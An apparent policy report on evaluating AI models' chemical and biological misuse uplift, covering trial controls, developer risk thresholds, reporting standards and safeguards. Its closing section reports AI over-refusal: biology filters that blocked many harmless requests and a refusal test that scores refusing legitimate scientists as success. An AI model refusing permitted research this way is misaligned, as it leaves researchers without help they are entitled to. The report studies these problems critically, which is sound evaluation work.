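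When a model can run only a limited number of experiments, its performance depends partly on when it repeats one. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 noisy measurements each in a simulated search for the best of 160,000 candidates. A high reading might come from a good candidate or from noise. Testing the candidate again helps to show which, but leaves one fewer measurement for new candidates. Because Karim and Keon knew every candidate's true value, they could separate what a model lost by never testing the best candidates from what it lost by testing a good one but finally choosing a worse one.

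On an artificial set of candidates, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats and explored too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% on repeats and often chose its winner based on a single measurement. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 44%, was closest to the 24% to 38% used by two simple scripted strategies. All five models still chose a worse candidate than either script. On real protein data, the results were more mixed, and some models matched the simplest script.

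The two problems needed different remedies. A list of untried candidates reduced repetition in all three models that repeated too much, which suggests that they had trouble coming up with new candidates themselves. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, replacing the last round with repeats of its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing badly. The models had no tools and no memory beyond a record of past results, so an agent with tools and more memory might do better. Still, a model that diagnoses a failure well may waste its remaining attempts.

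### Controls that separate diagnosis from search

A model could improve an experiment by working out why earlier versions failed, or by proposing many plausible changes and using laboratory results to identify the good ones. Neither OpenAI study included the controls needed to distinguish between these. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) includes such controls. Its agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose 1,000 of about 8,000 genes over ten rounds, looking for those whose removal changed a particular feature of cells. The experimental results came from an existing dataset, so the researchers could repeat every condition 100 times.

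| Method | Average number of relevant genes found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Model given shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Standard optimization method | 19.5 |
| Model given no results | 20.4 |
| Model given true results | 29.3 |

Choosing experiments at random shows what the size of the search achieves without any skill. The model that saw no results shows what prior knowledge adds, which here was about half of the full system's advantage over chance. The standard method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiments, so it shows what ordinary statistics can do with the same feedback. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that they used a fairly weak version of this method.

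One of these controls shuffles the results, so the prompt has the same form and the same number of successes and failures, but they are attached to the wrong genes. A model that does as well with shuffled results as with real ones could not be learning from what happened to each gene. Sonnet 4.6 did much worse with shuffled results than with real ones, and slightly worse than with no results.

Earlier models had failed this test. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse with shuffled results on similar tasks, averaging 54 hits across five datasets, compared with 53 when the results were true. Newer models do use feedback, but how much it helps varies. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as expected by chance with earlier results and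 4.38 times as many without them. Withholding results therefore lowered its score by about 7%, compared with about 30% for Sonnet 4.6 in the study by Wainrib and colleagues. A system trained on past experiments started more slowly than Gemini but kept improving after Gemini levelled off.

Evaluators can also remove prior knowledge by hiding the names of the variables. *Introducing leapbench* reports that when Pareto gave models and a standard optimizer the same unlabelled parameters, no model consistently beat the optimizer. Evaluators also need the random control, because an optimizer may be no better than chance. *LLM-guided acquisition improves pathway-specific Perturb-seq design under experimental budgets* reports that common methods for choosing gene experiments often fail to beat random selection.

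The Red Queen Bio study could have included all these controls with 2,200 reactions, about 6% of the number of mixtures tested at Ginkgo. This would cover five conditions (true results, shuffled results, no results, a standard optimizer and random changes), each with 44 reactions and ten repeats. The random changes should stay within the ranges the model was allowed to use, since arbitrary changes to a working procedure would mostly ruin it and make the model look better by comparison.

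Passing these tests would show that a model learns from results, but not that it can diagnose failures. Sonnet 4.6 often succeeded by finding one relevant gene and then testing its close relatives, which is an efficient way to search but doesn't require explaining why anything failed. The prompt also listed the most common opening letters of successful genes' names, so software had already done some of the pattern-finding.

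The planted faults that Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest for human trials could also test a model's diagnosis. An evaluator could secretly weaken an ingredient between rounds in half of the runs and require the model to predict the result of a check before seeing it. A model that was only searching through variants might recover by switching to a different one, but it would have no reason to propose the check that identified the fault. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) similarly grades what agents discover separately from what they learn. The evaluator should also record whether the next experiment follows from the diagnosis, because *GeneBench Pro*, the successor to GeneBench, again finds a consistent gap between noticing a problem and acting on it.

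### Limits for judging misuse

Both OpenAI studies show that a model can adapt its proposals when they are carried out competently, but not that a novice could use those proposals. The robot in the Red Queen Bio study produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did with the same procedures. Its results still ranked the two procedures correctly, but a novice with equally poor technique might get too few colonies to tell a good variant from a bad one. OpenAI says that laboratory work involves practical details that need experienced operators.

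The goals were also unusually easy to measure. Counting colonies or reading fluorescence gives a number within a day or two that shows how much a change helped. Novices, by contrast, often get no product at all, and that result can have many causes. The Red Queen Bio scientists also started from a procedure that already worked, so GPT-5 had to improve it rather than fix a complete failure.

Few people could run as many experiments as Ginkgo, which generated almost 150,000 data points, far more than any novice in the Active Site trial could have produced. The 44 reactions in the Red Queen Bio study are closer to what a small group could manage. Results from one system also may not carry over to another. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in clearly visible amounts.

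OpenAI was also testing its own model. Everyone named on the Ginkgo preprint works or has worked for one of the two companies, which funded the study. The companies chose the task and decided when to change the conditions, and outsiders cannot tell whether they tried other tasks that went badly. An independent group could repeat the comparison with the controls fixed in advance.

These limits matter less for a trained team, which may be able to pay for dozens of trials, or for a novice who hires an automated laboratory. Both would still need a quick and reliable measure of success, which might be hard to get for a dangerous project without taking serious risks.

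## How developers turn these results into risk decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how dangerous it is and which safeguards it needs. Few developers have laboratory results for the model by then, so they rely mostly on question sets, computer tasks and small planning exercises. Reflection AI and Anthropic, which both published model reports in 2026, judge risk from such results in different ways.

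### Reflection's comparison with other open models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological and chemical risks of Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), as "Limited". This means that releasing Beam does not materially expand the threat beyond that from comparable open-weight models, so a model can know a lot about dangerous biology and still get this rating.

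Beam scored far above experts on troubleshooting questions. On the text-only part of an updated Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts. On questions about practical work with human pathogens, it scored 61%, well above the 31% needed to beat the median expert. But all 13 open models that Reflection AI tested beat the median expert on the pathogen questions, with scores from 48.3% to Beam's 61%. The rating depends on how Beam compares with those models.

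Reflection also ran a planning trial. Twenty people with no background in science or technology had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, so there was no comparison group working without a model. An expert graded each plan pass or fail on 14 weighted indicators, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far through the sequence of stages the plan succeeded.

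Under this weighting, an early mistake lowers a plan's score only a little. Suppose the indicators have equal weights and follow the order of the work, that together with the progress score they total 100 points, and that progress is counted only up to the first failure. A plan that passes the first seven indicators then scores 50, while one that fails the first and passes seven later ones scores 40, although nobody following it could get past the first stage. The rubric's designers also deliberately left out several key indicators so that the rubric could not help an attacker, so even a perfect score would not show that a plan was complete.

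The weighting hardly affected the result, because nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, where one user's score of 56 made up about 85% of the group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial had no control arm, so it could not measure uplift, but it does suggest an upper limit. The ten Beam users could not have scored below zero without the model, so it cannot have raised their average by more than about 0.4 points.

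However, ten people are too few to rule out occasional success. If a quarter of all Beam users could write a good plan, a group of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The Kimi K3 user who scored 56 also deserves attention apart from the averages, since an attack needs only one capable person.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial did not capture troubleshooting, laboratory skill or access to equipment, and says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. Its computer tasks do allow retries. In one DNA design task, Beam had three attempts at each of ten problems, passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed (82%) and solved every problem at least once. In the other two attempts, it kept calling a tool with incorrect arguments until time ran out, and Reflection left these out of the score. Both were failures of troubleshooting, and counting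 them as failed attempts lowers the pass rate to 77%.

Comparing a model with what people can already download makes sense for a single release, because withholding Beam would not stop anyone from using Kimi K3. But small increases can add up over a series of releases. If each new model raised novices' success rate by two percentage points and every developer considered two points immaterial, ten releases would raise it by twenty points without any developer reporting a material change. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a control arm with only the internet, would show the total increase.

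### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds that do not depend on other companies' models. CB-1 concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Developers can treat a model as having a capability without proof that it does. Anthropic set the precedent with Claude Opus 4, applying its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out the level of uplift that called for them (*System card*, 2025). The evidence included a planning trial with 8 to 10 people per condition. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives the trial's uplift ratios as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4. A trial that small could not have proved or excluded uplift of that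 size, but this uncertainty is enough to justify safeguards under a rule that requires developers to exclude uplift.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, among the evaluations that inform its CB-1 judgement. Open models now beat experts on that test, so it can hardly rule out CB-1 for a leading model.

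For CB-2, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Anthropic reports that the two differed "only modestly" across its evaluations, and that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 from meeting CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and good results elsewhere do not make up for them. A scoring rule that gives zero for a failed critical step works the same way. This approach suits work where each step depends on the last.

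A model's weakness rules out serious uplift only if the user cannot make up for it. A model that often misjudges results cannot replace an expert, but it might save an expert months of work, because the expert would catch the misjudgements. Tests of the model working alone would underestimate this danger. To measure it, evaluators would have to compare experts who have the model with similar experts who don't, and record which of the model's errors the first group caught.

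"Only modestly" is also a margin stated in words, so readers cannot tell how much better a model could be before Anthropic changed its decision. Comparisons with earlier models save time but carry over any mistake in the earlier assessment. Anthropic had used the same method for Claude Opus 5, which it judged not to exceed the chemical and biological risk of Mythos 5. Small improvements could add up here too. Naming specific weaknesses offers some protection, because a model that overcame all of them could no longer be judged below the threshold on those grounds. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so a "no" from September may not mean quite the same as one from June.

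### What STREAM asks developers to report

McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM standard in August 2025 so that outsiders could check judgements like these. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the evaluators built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's best performance, the scores, the human baseline and the interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The total measures only how well the developer describes its tests, so a complete description of a poor test can earn full marks.

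The standard's most useful criterion for risk decisions covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a developer that commits in advance to treating a score below 60% on troubleshooting questions, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that the capability is absent. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it is present and would call for more testing. The standard also covers what findings would overturn the developer's conclusion, whether evaluators disagreed, and how much time they had to interpret the results before deployment.

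Reflection's report gives the size of the full virology test, so readers can see that Beam answered 107 of the 279 questions and skipped the 172 that include images. The 52% score is therefore a poor measure of how well Beam interprets visual evidence.

None of the 28 criteria covers unnoticed failures or recovery. The closest criterion is the number of evaluation runs, which shows how much a model's answers vary but not whether anyone corrected a mistake. One reason is that McCaslin and colleagues wrote the criteria for benchmarks and offer only preliminary guidance on trials with people. A version for trials could cover recovery by requiring a few lines in a report on how many attempts participants made, how many failures they noticed before a final test revealed them, and how many of those they fixed.

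Perhaps few developers follow the STREAM standard closely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to examine the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cites STREAM as finding that no model report met its criteria.

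### The Threshold Exceedance Framework

STREAM lets each developer choose its own thresholds. Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, which also built the rubric for Reflection's trial, proposed specific ones in July 2026. Their framework has three groups of criteria:

- **Participants** must have a little relevant training. For chemistry and biology, this means at least one college-level course but no completed degree in the field.
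- **Scenarios** must aim at 100 or more casualties and cover several stages of an attack, from acquiring resources to deployment.
- **The model** must provide material uplift, expert-level instruction, interactive technical guidance, and plans that experts consider reliable enough to work. It exceeds the overall threshold only if it meets all four conditions.

The researchers report testing a pre-release Amazon model with 527 people, although the group sizes in their results add up to 531. One group planned an attack with a search engine, another used the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. The researchers call the model's benefit to people starting from scratch "generative" uplift and its benefit to people revising a plan "revisionist" uplift. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each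 plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of a measure's scale in both comparisons.

| Result for plans written with the model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Instruction rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
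| Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | – |

Only the radiological results met every condition. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the researchers report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a repeat test.

The reliability result depends heavily on the thresholds, which the researchers based on how often known plots had led to an attack. Radiological plots had rarely done so, so the delivery threshold was only 7% for radiological plans, compared with 55% for chemical plans. The chemical plans reached 11%, which would have passed the radiological threshold. This condition also includes only plans written with the model, so it has no control arm and cannot be used to measure what the model added.

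The revision comparison has a related flaw. Everyone who revised a plan had both the model and four more hours. People usually improve a draft when they return to it, so some of the apparent revisionist uplift may come from the extra time. Also requiring an improvement in the generative comparison partly protects against this error. It would be better to have the control group return on the second day and revise their plans with a search engine.

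The 10% rule can also miss help that is spread across many stages. Suppose a model raised the chance of success at each of five independent stages from 50% to 59%. No stage would improve by ten percentage points, and neither would the chance of completing all five, which would rise from 3.1% to 7.1%. The model would therefore show no material uplift on any measure of success, despite more than doubling the completion rate. The rule can also overstate help, because a large improvement at one stage counts as material even if the plan fails at the next. The graders rated each stage as if all earlier ones had succeeded.

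Revising a plan is the part of the framework most similar to troubleshooting. A model that finds a flaw in someone's draft does part of what a helper would do after a failed experiment. But the participants got no sign that anything was wrong with their plans, and the framework does not require evaluators to record attempts, unnoticed failures or recovery. "Reliability" refers only to the experts' estimate of the chance of success.

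The researchers' stronger reason for excluding trained people is that company policies mostly concern whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which is what the framework tests. Their other reason is that trained people's existing ability would inflate the measured effect. It would not do so in a controlled comparison, because equally trained people in the control arm would have the same ability.

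### Chemistry

Companies usually assess chemical and biological risks together, but they have much less evidence about chemistry. Reflection AI tested Beam's chemical knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Beam scored 62.4%, and the other models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. If Beam guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about half of the answers.

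WMDP-Chem consists of standalone multiple-choice questions on topics from general knowledge to analysis and verification. The model doesn't write anything. The evaluator checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Reflection notes that the test does not show whether a model can combine its knowledge in a task with several steps. Reflection based its "Limited" rating for chemical risk on this test and an outside evaluation, without a chemical version of its planning trial.

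Other public tests come closer to troubleshooting or planning. *LabOPBench* tests how well models interpret problems in organic synthesis, but it does not measure misuse. Meta's planning exercise for Llama 3 covered both chemical and biological attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts across several kinds of weapon, which found no significant uplift from Claude 3. The paper's own chemical trial had 137 participants. The technical quality of their plans did not improve, but participants who revised a plan with AI help did better on some operational measures.

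The chemical grades also show how hard it is to estimate success from a plan. On average, the technical experts rated mass casualties about as likely as delivering the weapon at all, which implies that almost every delivery would cause mass casualties. In the historical data behind the thresholds, attackers used a chemical agent in 214 plots and caused 100 or more casualties in 11 of them, or about 5%. The scenario involved a crowded event, which could explain some of the gap, but the experts may also have overlooked much of what can go wrong in the final stage of an attack.

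The same paper lists three wet-lab uplift trials, all biological. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Llama 3 exercise, but it suggests that nobody has yet published a wet-lab uplift trial in chemistry.

Biological results apply only partly to chemistry. The arithmetic of repeated attempts and the problems with generous rubrics and missing control arms apply to any long task. The size of the uplift probably differs, because the work fails in different ways. Biologists can often grow more of a sample from a small success, whereas chemists usually lose some material at every step. Five steps that each keep 60% of the material leave about 8% of it, so a chemist can succeed at every step and still end up with too little. A failed attempt may also injure the chemist, which limits how many attempts they can make. The gap between 69% and 19% in the expert-level ratings is another reason not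 to treat the two fields alike, although different experts graded them and may have had different standards.

A chemical trial could use a harmless multi-step synthesis and ask participants, before each laboratory analysis, whether they thought the step had worked. Comparing their answers with the analysis would show directly how often they missed a failure.

### How often to run laboratory trials

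Luca Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check whether question sets and computer tasks predict laboratory performance. Developers would still rely on these faster tests for most releases. More frequent trials would be hard to sustain. The Active Site trial took more than half a year from its first session to publication, while Anthropic published four system cards between June 9 and September 22, 2026.

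Evaluators would check a question set by giving it to the models that the trial participants used. If scores rose from one trial to the next but participants did no better in the laboratory, developers would have reason to stop treating the scores as a warning about novices. If laboratory results improved while scores stayed flat, the questions would be missing something important.

Each trial would give only a rough estimate of uplift, however. The Active Site trial's confidence interval for the difference in completion rates was about 17 percentage points wide. With two trials of that precision, the measured uplift would have to change by about 12 points for the change to be statistically significant.

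Larger trials would be more precise but expensive. With full attendance, the 153 Active Site participants would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory, not counting staff time for supervision and sample testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the control arm's odds of finishing, a trial would need about 315 people per group, or some 98,000 laboratory hours in total.

An easier task would help more than a larger trial. If half the control arm could finish, about 105 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a shorter task would also take each person fewer hours. A short trial with a planted fault would be weak evidence of whether people could complete a long project, but evaluators could repeat it every six months and run the full sequence less often.

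### Precaution and its costs

Developers have to act before this evidence arrives, and a null result should reassure them only to the extent that the trial could have detected an effect. The Active Site trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Someone who initially thought a doubling was as likely as no effect should still think, after the null result, that there is about a 40% chance of a doubling.

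How much caution is reasonable also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. McCaslin and colleagues point out that releasing open weights is often irreversible. Anthropic can tighten Opus 5.5's safeguards if a later trial finds uplift, but Reflection cannot recall copies of Beam that people have downloaded. Reflection therefore needed stronger evidence than Anthropic, yet its human trial had only 20 people and no control group. Its best defence is that similar models were already available. This limits the harm one more release can do, but does not show that any of these models is safe.

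Restrictions can also block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. The company still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards had stopped many harmless requests.

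False positives are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and a filter blocks 95% of such requests and 5% of legitimate ones. It would then block more than 5,000 legitimate requests for every dangerous one. Cutting the false positives by 85% would reduce that number to about 800. This would not weaken the protection if the filter still caught the same dangerous requests, but reports of how many blocks a company has removed do not show whether the filter still catches them.

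Refusal tests can miss the harm to legitimate research. In a SecureBio test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, Beam refused 64.6% of the 398 requests it was supposed to refuse and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. But 149 of those 398 requests concerned legitimate research that someone could exploit. The test counts refusing a scientist who asks such a question as a success, and Reflection AI notes that a high refusal rate does not measure how much refusals hinder legitimate biology.

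Troubleshooting makes it harder to prevent misuse without hindering research, because a question about a failed experiment often looks the same whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker asks it. Trained people also probably gain the most from the answer, so the restrictions that prevent the most harm may also hinder science the most. Checking who is asking might separate the two groups, which blocking whole subjects does not do. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biological research the safeguards impede can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

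Verifying users seems a better response to incomplete evidence than either open access or a permanent block on whole fields. It may miss a dangerous person who works at a respectable institution, as the FBI concluded had happened in the anthrax case, and it may exclude students or independent researchers. It also works only for models that a company hosts itself. A developer of open weights has to decide once for all future users, which is a reason to wait for a study with a proper control arm before releasing a model that outscores experts at troubleshooting.
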